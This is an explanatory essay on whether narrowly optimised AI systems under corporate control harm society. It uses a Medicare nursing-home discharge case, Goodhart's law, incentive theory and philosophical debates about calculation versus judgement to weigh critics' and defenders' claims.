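# Societal harms from narrowly optimised AI under corporate control

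## The claim, its terms and the systems it covers

Critics of commercial artificial intelligence argue that firms build systems to score well on measurable tasks, deploy them for profit, and in doing so displace human judgement and benefit themselves while harming the public. Defenders reply that calculation often leads to better decisions than people make, that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction costs less, and that competition, law and ordinary institutions restrain firms. The dispute covers software as varied as insurers' scoring programs, social media feeds, rent-setting tools and chatbots.

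An insurance case from Wisconsin illustrates most of the points the two sides dispute. In 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A program called nH Predict, made by the company naviHealth, estimated her stay at 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that June recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, reach the bathroom or push a walker without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, reported her case in 2023 in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Walter spent her life savings while she fought the decision. More than a year later a federal judge called it "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

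nH Predict works by comparison. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions about daily function, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program then looks for similar people among past patients. It drew on 4 million records when MedCity News (2018) described it, and on 6 million by the time of Ross and Herman's reporting. Out comes an estimated length of stay and a target date for discharge.

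A system's *objective* is the quantity that people train or instruct it to increase. naviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs in use, but the company's descriptions imply an objective of matching predicted stays to the stays of comparable patients. *Calculative performance* is how well a system does on a task like this one, where the result is a number. If Walter had gone home on day 20, the program's prediction would have been off by 3.4 days.

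Length of stay is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a patient's readiness to go home, and it can easily fail to reflect that readiness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that stays depend on family support, on the patient's home and on what the patient can afford. The database records a patient who leaves early because the money has run out as a short stay. *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, 2019), a paper for naviHealth, explains that the comparison records came from nursing homes that did best on both efficiency and patients' recovery of function. The resulting figures, which the paper calls "utilization targets", are therefore partly forecasts and partly goals.

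*Judgement* means deciding what matters in a particular case, weighing it, and answering for the decision. A therapist exercises judgement when deciding that the fact that Walter lives alone outweighs how similar patients fared. American regulators make a similar distinction. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the agency that runs Medicare, allows insurers to use an algorithm to help predict the length of a patient's stay. It forbids them to end care on the prediction alone, and requires that someone first reassess the individual patient.

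*Corporate control* means that a firm chooses the objective, runs the system and takes the profit. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, managers then told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's projections in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, ten patients projected to stay 100 days in total could stay 101. Several former employees thought the program helpful and objected only to how managers used it. UnitedHealth denies that the program or the target decides coverage, and says that medical directors do so using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesman called the predictions "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, although the company's website was advertising the money it saved insurers.

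Walter's story runs together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The systems are narrow: they pursue something measurable and miss what the measure leaves out.
2. They displace human judgement, because people defer to them or lose the skill to do otherwise.
3. The objectives that firms choose depart from the public's interest.
4. Nothing corrects the result, whether competition, law, appeals or professional standards.

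A public hospital with no shareholders could run nH Predict, and the program would be just as narrow. Walter won her appeal, so her case counts against the claim that nothing corrects the result, though a correction that comes after the patient's savings are gone is a poor one. The claims also call for different remedies. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes a system that reliably does what its developers want from one that avoids creating or worsening harmful trends in society. More accurate training would help if nH Predict's forecasts were inaccurate, but it would not fix a discharge target that managers had set too tight.

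Critics sometimes treat it as settled that AI is narrow. Svensson (2021), in *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron*, argues that the "intelligence" in the name mostly refers to narrow calculating tasks, and that the systems often fail when moved from rule-bound settings to messy social ones. His examples of success are programs that won at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy. He was writing before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs software is much harder to describe as narrow than a chess program is.

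### Four kinds of system

The systems in dispute differ in what their owners set them to increase.

Scoring systems assign a number to a person, such as the chance that they will miss a court date or default on a loan, or the number of days they are likely to spend in a nursing home. Their makers aim for accuracy on past records. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges see such scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They also report that most scoring systems are tested for predictive accuracy, with no comparable check on whether the people scored end up better off.

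To train a predictive model, developers start with past cases whose outcomes are known. The model contains adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how much each fact about a case counts. A training procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test the model on cases they held back. A good score means the model reproduces the record, but the record may contain bad decisions, and the next hospital to use the model may differ from the one that supplied the data. Liu and colleagues note that outside researchers tested a widely used model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

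Ranked feeds choose the order in which posts, videos or products appear on a screen. The usual objective is *engagement*, meaning measured use of a product, such as views, clicks, replies and time spent. The system estimates how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching each item, combines these estimates with a formula the firm chose, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top. It is trained much like a scoring system, except that new records arrive constantly and the feed helps to produce them, since people can click only on what they see. Jha and colleagues use feeds to show how a system can work as designed and still be called misaligned, since a recommender may maximise clicks as intended while critics hold it responsible for addiction or polarisation.

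Pricing systems estimate how many buyers will accept each possible price and pick the price that brings in the most revenue. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats. At $1,000 a month, tenants rent 95 of them, which brings in $95,000. At $1,100, they rent only 90, but the revenue is $99,000. A system that maximises revenue recommends the higher rent, which leaves five more flats empty, and its calculation does not include the households that would have lived in them.

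Developers train chatbots on several objectives in successive stages. They start with a neural network, a very large set of nodes joined by weighted connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same basic procedure used for scoring systems, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. Developers also set tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, and reinforce successful attempts. These later stages, together with extra computing when the chatbot is used, account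 for a growing share of recent gains in ability.

The firm that deploys the chatbot adds the last layer, a set of instructions that users usually do not see. These may tell the model to keep to banking questions or to mention the firm's own products. Corporate control of a chatbot may therefore involve two companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations choose the training objectives. Any business that rents access to a model can write instructions for it at almost no cost.

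### Grades of evidence

The evidence on the four claims varies a great deal in quality. Four grades sort it:

- Strong: several sound causal studies of real use agree.
- Moderate: there is one such study, or consistent observation.
- Weak: the support comes from simulation, self-report or an allegation that nobody has tested.
- Argument only: there are no data.

The same scale applies to a defender who holds that appeals protect patients and to a critic who holds that they do not.

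In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, so a large difference between the groups afterwards very probably comes from the system. Georgia State University ran a six-year trial of an advising scheme that used student data, and Liu and colleagues report that the scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 57% is 7 percentage points, which is a 14% increase on the starting figure. The trial tested the whole scheme, including the advisers, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed. A trial's result may also not hold elsewhere, and people may not use the system they are given. In another trial that Liu and colleagues describe, employment caseworkers chosen at random got a program that recommended courses for jobseekers, but they mostly ignored it.

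In a natural experiment, an accident of law or business determines who is exposed to a system and who is not, as when a company switches on a feature in one region months before another. Such an experiment can reveal effects under ordinary conditions and on a scale no trial could reach, but something else may have changed at the same time. For example, courts that adopted risk scores often did so during wider reforms of prosecution, and either change could have caused a fall in the jail population.

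Before-and-after figures are weaker still, because they have no comparison group. Leibensberger reports that at one health plan average nursing-home stays fell from a high of 18.7 days to a low of 14.1, while returns to hospital dropped by 3% and patients recovered about as much function as before. Those figures favour naviHealth's defenders, since they show no obvious harm to patients from shorter stays. But they are the company's own, they cover a period when much else in American health care was changing, and the 3% could be either a relative drop or a drop in percentage points.

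Many studies measure things with no natural unit, such as loneliness or political hostility, and report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a group spreads around its average. When the spread is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 54th from the bottom, a change few people would notice in themselves. An effect of 0.5 would move them to about 69th.

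Surveys can show how common an experience or opinion is if the sample resembles the population. Ross and Herman interviewed five former naviHealth employees for one of their articles. A survey of all the case managers could have shown what share of them felt the same pressure, but not whether patients fared worse. Survey answers can also be inaccurate, because people often misreport their own habits. In simulations, researchers have AI models trade in an invented market or advise invented customers. These experiments can show that a mechanism can produce some harm under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory.

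Court records can reveal internal documents and sworn testimony that a firm would never publish, and a judge's finding, like the one in Walter's case, settles what happened to a particular person. A complaint, however, is only one side's account. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that two patients' estates filed against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also says that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure taken from a different insurance market. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals reveal very little about the other 99,800 denials, since people with the strongest cases are likely to be the ones who appeal. In May 2026, two and a half years after the estates sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota was still resetting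 the deadlines for gathering evidence (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

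## The argument that calculation displaces judgement

Suppose the Minnesota lawsuit showed that nH Predict was almost always right about how long patients would need to stay. Some critics would still object to it. They hold that certain decisions ought to stay with people even where a computer would make them well, because handing them over changes who answers for the decision and, in time, what people think it is about. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its main holders between them supply these steps:

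1. Some decisions call for judgement, which includes answering for the result.
2. Computers calculate. They process data towards goals that people fixed beforehand, and they have no stake in the outcome.
3. A computer that takes such a decision therefore takes it on the wrong basis, even when its answer is right.
4. The people around the computer defer to its output, and nobody answers for the result.
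5. As this becomes routine, people treat the calculated answer as the right one and stop noticing that they had a moral question to decide.
6. So people ought not to give computers such decisions, however well the computers perform.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to this view partly through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966 and which imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords, ranked them, and used a rule attached to the highest-ranked one to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. A user who typed "Everybody laughs at me" might therefore be asked who they were thinking of. The program understood nothing,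 yet its users quickly became emotionally involved with it, which startled Weizenbaum.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued for a limit on what people should let computers do. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes the central passage, in which Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but "they ought not be given such tasks". They might even get some cases right, though on grounds that no human being should accept. He considered the limit ethical, so advances in engineering would not remove it by themselves. He argued that people should not give computers work that demands wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

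Part of Weizenbaum's reasoning concerned responsibility. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) compared two kinds of software. Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory, so a user who disputed its answer could argue about the mathematics. The systems that selected targets in Vietnam had no such theory. Teams of programmers had patched them together over years and then moved on. Officials ended up deciding by criteria that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could change the systems much without breaking them. Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility "has altogether evaporated".

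That description fits a neural network even better than it fitted the software of 1972. A training procedure sets the weights, so no programmer ever knew why each one has its particular value.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book harshly. He read it as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied making that claim and said he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He argued that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of experience from a person's, so its intelligence must remain "alien" to some human affairs. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counterexample of people who can neither see nor hear, whose experience is also very unusual but who arrive at views of the world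 much like everyone else's.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about therapy by computer. Weizenbaum feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and he pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but does terrible harm. McCarthy answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality does not cure them. He also asked whether it would be immoral to try to build a psychiatric program if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as is customary in medicine.

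McCarthy's argument is stronger. If patients come to see themselves as objects, that is a side-effect a trial could look for. Weizenbaum's best reply is that the damage would fall on the whole culture over decades, so trials of individual patients would miss it. He may be right, but then his prohibition rests on a prediction about society for which he offered little evidence.

### Calculation before computers

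The worry that calculation displaces judgement predates AI. Max Weber, the German sociologist who died in 1920, used the word *rationalisation* for a long process in which efficient, predictable rules replace tradition and personal rule. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) treats government use of AI as the latest stage of this process. Weber thought bureaucracy was efficient and treated people equally, but he also feared an "iron cage" of rules that would leave little room for individual freedom, in a world where people believed they could "master all things by calculation".

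Mökander and Schroeder distinguish the harms of AI that fails to work as advertised from the harms of AI that pursues one goal too well. They imagine a government that uses AI to adjust its tax policy until economic inequality falls. They conclude that such a system is feasible but would shut out competing political values and override citizens' own sense of what they owe one another, a problem that more accurate software would make worse.

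The German philosopher Martin Heidegger made a broader claim in a public address in 1955. He distinguished calculative thinking, which works out how to reach given ends, from meditative thinking, which reflects on the meaning of what one is doing. A person can think calculatively without numbers or a computer, for example when planning a career. Heidegger feared that people would one day accept calculative thinking as the only kind. His claim is so general that it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

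### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, gives the most careful modern account of the distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A system is *reckoning* when it processes representations without being committed to whether the world is as they represent it. *Judgement* is deliberation by someone committed to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in the situation at hand. In the abstract of *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the book, Smith predicts "world-changing reckoning systems" but sees nothing in current AI that comes close to judgement.

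Judgement requires telling a thing from a description of it and caring about the difference. Smith thinks AI systems don't care. In a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, they "don't give a damn". This could matter for nH Predict, because the nursing-home records behind it include short stays that ended only because the money ran out. A therapist who knew why such a stay ended would discount it, because she cares about recovery and the record is only evidence of that. The program could discount it too, though, if the database recorded the reason for discharge. Smith could answer that somebody first had to notice that this information was missing, but a current chatbot can point out that sort of gap when asked to look.

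Smith's standard is also very demanding, and he accepts that people often fall short of it. A magistrate who sentences the thirtieth defendant of the day from a table of penalties may be reckoning too, rather than judging. Smith does not give a test for which tasks need judgement. A utilitarian would reject the division between reckoning and judgement, because utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and finding that act is a kind of calculation.

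Smith would let people use reckoning systems only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every inference and every piece of data involved. If that condition is read literally, nobody could meet it for a chatbot trained on much of the internet.

### What happens inside firms

The management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) apply Smith's distinction to organisations in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. They start from the observation that morality and decisions shape each other. People decide by the standards they have, but a way of deciding that seems to work becomes routine, and people come to see the routine as right. So if a calculation makes the decisions, it also helps to set people's moral standards.

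They then argue that the influence runs mostly one way, because judgement can use reckoning, as when a doctor consults a blood test, but reckoning has no place for judgement. An algorithm can take account of a moral consideration only if somebody has stated it in advance, in general terms that a computer can process. Moser and colleagues follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form the standard for a decision while making it, and that applying a ready-made standard is not judgement. They call the conversion of judgement into reckoning "ontological assimilation".

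One of their examples is the fitness tracker, which reduces health to a handful of measurements and prompts the wearer to meet a preset standard, so that the wearer asks whether they hit the number instead of how they feel. In the MIT Sloan Management Review, the same scholars warn managers that what people believe to be right may become simply the "correct" result of a calculation.

The discharge target at naviHealth shows how this could happen in a firm. Whether a patient is well enough to go home is partly a moral question, because it depends on how much pain and risk she should have to bear. Staff can check from a spreadsheet whether her stay is within 1% of the projection, and those who do this all year might stop raising the question about pain. However, several former naviHealth employees went on objecting to how managers used the program, so they at least had not forgotten what was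 at stake.

Moser and colleagues have little faith in "responsible AI", the effort to build human values into software, because it turns values into design requirements, which is the conversion they object to. Surveying the public and programming the majority's answer, as the Moral Machine experiment might suggest for self-driving cars, would replace judgement with a popular vote. Codes of conduct for engineers have a poor record. They conclude that firms will drift towards letting algorithms decide if they believe they are in control while the algorithms are already shaping their standards. They would keep AI for reckoning tasks and have business schools teach more judgement.

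Their evidence is thin for such a large claim. It consists mostly of illustrations, such as drivers in Marseille who followed their navigation systems into the harbour, and they don't measure anyone's moral views before and after a firm adopts an algorithm. Part of their technical case is also out of date. They assumed that an algorithm needs a morality stated in universal terms, independent of time and place, but a user can now describe one patient's circumstances to a chatbot in ordinary words and get advice that takes account of them. The firm still fixes the training objective and the hidden instructions beforehand, so a narrower version of their point still holds.

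### Magnifica Humanitas

The most prominent recent statement of the argument is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal teaching letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers.

In paragraphs 92 to 112, Leo objects to a culture in which efficiency becomes the measure of everything. By that measure, a shorter nursing-home stay is an improvement unless some other number gets worse, and nobody measures a patient's fear of going home alone. He also objects to decisions that nobody is accountable for, as Weizenbaum did in 1972.

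Leo adds a concern about exclusion that looks neutral. A lender's program might, for example, mark down short credit histories, applying the same rule to everyone but turning away most recent immigrants. This can happen without any employee disliking immigrants, which leaves rejected applicants with no prejudiced person to accuse. An openly hostile loan officer would do similar damage but would be easier to identify and dismiss.

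Leo also argues that aligning AI with chosen values is not enough if only a few people choose them. This differs from the objection of Moser and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can put morality into software without ruining it. Leo's objection holds even if engineers succeed completely, because the AI would then spread the values of the few who chose. The objection also becomes stronger as AI improves, and the cost of training a leading system keeps the number of choosers small.

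Someone has to choose, and the alternative may be thousands of caseworkers whose values nobody has written down. Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage for democracies, because people who want a computer to optimise a policy must first state its goal explicitly, which opens the goal to public debate. That works for a tax code that a parliament has to pass. But a company can keep its objective secret, and even if it publishes its principles, the public has no vote on them.

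### Can machines judge, and does anyone answer?

The argument combines two claims that have held up very differently. The first is about capability, that machines cannot judge, and the second is about responsibility, that nobody answers for what machines decide.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published the same month, reports that the company's diagnostic system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. These results show that computers can do more than follow recipes, contrary to what some people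 claimed.

Weizenbaum never said that, and Smith expected reckoning to become enormously powerful. Both could add that others can check a proof or a diagnosis, whereas a correct diagnosis does not settle whether a frail patient of 85 should have the operation. The distinction is fair, but it becomes an evasion if critics reclassify each new success as reckoning. They need to say what they mean by judgement. If it is an ability to notice what matters in a case and weigh it sensibly, researchers can test for it, and confident claims that machines will never have it look unwise. If it requires a stake in the outcome, current systems may well lack it, but their decisions aren't necessarily worse.

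The claim about responsibility still holds, because a decision can be correct without anyone being answerable for it. Someone who loses her care needs a person who can explain the decision, reconsider it and make good the loss. But Weizenbaum overstated the point when he wrote that no human is any longer responsible. A federal judge held Frances Walter's insurer to what it owed her, and Medicare's rules require someone to reassess the patient before care ends. Whether anyone is answerable for a decision depends on laws and on how organisations arrange their work.

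Better machines could still weaken those arrangements. A case manager whose program is right 95 times in 100 will have to explain herself if she overrides it and is wrong, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its record. She therefore has good reason to sign whatever it recommends, and the firm can then truthfully report that a human made every decision.

Without the claim about capability, however, the case for Weizenbaum's outright prohibition is much weaker. The rest of the argument supports a more modest rule that a computer should not settle a serious matter unless an identifiable person has the time, knowledge and authority to change the result and is accountable for it.

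### Officials who hide behind rules

Defenders of automation can fairly object that people evaded responsibility long before they had computers. An official who says "I don't make the rules" has already left the decision to a procedure. Weizenbaum's own material supports the objection. Berry notes that he quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on human policymakers in America who "did not judge; they calculated". Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, which required only arithmetic. Automation may even help. Mökander and Schroeder cite Sparks and Jayaram's argument that automating front-line officials' work frees citizens from those officials' arbitrary will, and so deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law.

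Weizenbaum replied with the example of his father, who used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could then read what was written, imagine its author, work out that person's values, and agree or disagree. He could not do this with the Pentagon's systems, which in a real sense had no authors. When an official hides behind a rule, a citizen can at least read the rule and a court can strike it down.

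This answer works well where the rule is public and nobody understands the system. It works less well against many company systems. UnitedHealth's 1% target was a written rule with human authors and was easy to understand, but patients could not dispute it because it was kept in internal documents until reporters obtained them.

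## The argument that firms optimise for the wrong things

Many critics of commercial AI object to the goals firms give computers rather than to computers making decisions. UnitedHealth's staff, for example, could have faced the same 1% target if people had made the projections by hand. If these critics are right, better software can make matters worse because it reaches the wrong target faster. Much of their reasoning comes from economics and predates the AI systems it is now applied to.

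### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

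Nursing-home stays show how this can happen. When nobody is trying to shorten stays, a short stay is fair evidence of a quick recovery, because people who recover quickly go home. An insurer that notices this might give its staff a target for short stays. They can meet it by helping patients recover sooner, or by stopping payment on the 17th day. The more often they stop payment, the less reliably a short stay indicates recovery.

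Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb. It does not indicate how far a measure will degrade, or when the damage outweighs the benefit of having a target.

### Paying for what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory predicted bonuses. They argued that most jobs have several parts, and employers can measure only some of them. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

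One of their cases is a homeowner who hires a builder. She can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he attends to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless to her. If she offers a bonus for punctuality, only the time he spends on finishing sooner earns him extra money, so he spends all his time on that. With a fixed fee, he has no financial reason to favour either and will divide his time as she asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is easy to measure.

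In a more general version of the model, the best bonus depends mainly on B₁ − kB₂. B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If an extra hour on speed is worth $10, an extra hour on care is worth $30, and each hour on speed displaces half an hour of care, then B₁ − kB₂ is 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5, and the firm should not reward speed at all. But k can also be negative, meaning that effort on one task increases effort on the other. For example, a caseworker who knows a file well may be both quicker and more careful, in which case rewarding speed also improves care.

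Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A manager who got a large bonus for either could neglect the restaurant's long-term value, because someone else owns it. This pattern fits their theory, though it might have other explanations.

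Their remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. An insurer, for example, could give software a strict speed target for sorting paperwork and leave discharge decisions to a clinician on a fixed salary.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and a designer gives the machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually cannot increase one attribute without reducing another. The paper proves that, under two conditions, a machine that keeps maximising any such objective will eventually push people's welfare below any given level.

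The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit per unit of resources. If the condition fails, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete objective. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall so low that the loss outweighs everything the machine has gained.

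A small example shows why both conditions matter. A claims team has 10 hours to divide between speed (*x* hours), which the firm measures, and care (*y* hours), which it does not. Suppose the value of the team's work to everyone affected is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour spent on either adds less value than the one before. The last column of the table uses natural logarithms instead of square roots.

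| Hours on speed | Hours on care | √*x* + √*y* | ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Speed and value rise together from the first row to the second. A firm that ran a trial over that range would conclude that speed was a good measure. Beyond five hours, the team keeps getting faster but its work becomes less valuable, and the firm's figures don't show that decline.

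With square roots the loss stops at 3.16, because the team cannot cut the time it spends on care below zero and spending none does only limited damage, whereas with logarithms the loss has no limit. The more realistic curve depends on what care prevents. Clumsy wording in a letter does limited damage, but an insurer that sends home a patient who cannot reach the bathroom may do damage that no amount of speed makes up for.

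The unlimited loss also depends on the firm giving care no weight at all. If the firm gave care even a tenth of the weight it gave speed, a team maximising the logarithmic version would spend about 9.1 hours on speed and 0.9 on care, for a value of 2.11. That is worse than where it started but far from catastrophic. This matters for chatbots because people comparing two answers can react to accuracy, tone and safety at once, so their ratings leave out less than click counts do.

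Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a social media feed as an example. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. In their calculation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens whichever two attributes the designer picks. The feed is invented, and only experiments with users can establish whether real feeds behave this way.

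They offer two remedies. A designer can require the machine to leave the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most. This works in the model if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A manager who reviewed the claims team every week could stop it near five hours each. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on objectives that fail to capture what people want, cites their work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises.

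### Why a firm may leave the error alone

In that model, the person who sets the objective also suffers when it goes wrong and so has a reason to revise it, whereas a firm may have none.

Sometimes the cost is an *externality*, meaning it falls on people outside the transaction. A daughter who gives up work to nurse a parent sent home too early bears a cost that appears in neither the insurer's accounts nor the software company's. Suppose faster decisions save the insurer $50 on each of 100 claims but cause ten families to lose $2,000 each in wages. The insurer gains $5,000 and the families lose $20,000, but a manager who looked only at the insurer's figures would call the change a success.

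The buyer may also not be the person affected. Insurers buy discharge software, employers buy hiring software and advertisers pay for feeds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", often on people who cannot opt out or get mistakes corrected. A patient cannot switch discharge programs the way a diner can switch restaurants.

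Competition, which usually disciplines firms, can make things worse here. Suppose one insurer gives its claims team time to work carefully and its rival does not. The careful insurer has higher costs, so it charges more. Customers can see the difference in premiums, but few can find out how often each company stops payments early, so the careful insurer loses business until it copies its rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts the same pressure on human oversight of AI, since a company that checks its systems closely may be slower than one that does not. Researchers have begun to test this pressure by having language models compete for simulated sales. A rule binding every insurer would remove the disadvantage of being careful, and many firms might welcome one.

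### Honest mistakes and convenient measures

A firm can choose a bad proxy by mistake, or it can keep one that suits the firm but is bad for other people. Jha and colleagues make a related distinction between harm from systems that do their task badly and harm from systems that do the wrong task well. They also note that developers may overlook a value, deploy a system carelessly or intend the harm.

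The sepsis model that missed 67% of cases looks like an honest mistake. A hospital gains nothing when its software overlooks a dangerous infection, so it has good reason to fix or drop the model once it learns of the failure. Better data and testing are the right remedies. They are much less useful where the firm profits from the error, because it then has little reason to adopt the better measure, and regulators or courts would have to make the harm expensive for it.

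It can be hard to tell whether a firm is pursuing the wrong target knowingly or by mistake. One clue is the direction of the errors. If a forecast of nursing-home stays is merely imprecise, it should be too long about as often as it is too short. Another clue is what the firm does when staff complain. UnitedHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1%, as one would expect either from a firm that profited from short stays or from managers who sincerely trusted the forecasts and thought their staff inconsistent. Many firms probably fall between the two, since a company has little reason to pay for measuring a harm that costs it nothing.

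### The argument from ownership

Some critics think the main problem is who owns the systems, rather than the use of proxies. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the best-known book in this tradition, is about companies that profit from collecting data about people's behaviour.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objects to the ambition of building machines that work without people and outperform them. It argues that this ambition concentrates power, because if success means that a machine does something alone, the best demonstration puts as many resources as possible into the machine and involves as few people as possible. Its example is GPT-3, an early large language model, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI, a company with about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. The paper estimates that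 the Soviet state planning agency had a similar ratio of investment to staff in 1975.

Siddarth and colleagues' economic evidence covers automation in general. Between 1947 and 1987, new kinds of work in the United States roughly made up for the work that machines took over. In later decades machines took over work faster, new work appeared more slowly and workers' share of income fell. Siddarth and colleagues also blame weaker regulation and the growing market power of large firms for these changes. Most of the changes happened before modern AI, so the figures are limited evidence about AI companies in particular. Their claim that the pursuit of general machine intelligence is unproductive is harder to defend now that general-purpose chatbots draft contracts and debug software. The success of these chatbots doesn't weaken the concern about concentrated power, and may strengthen it.

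The AI Now Institute goes further, arguing that the industry's path is harmful whether or not the technology works. It says people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. Both questions seem necessary, because a critic who ignores usefulness cannot weigh the harm a company does against its product's benefits to users, and a great many people evidently find chatbots useful.

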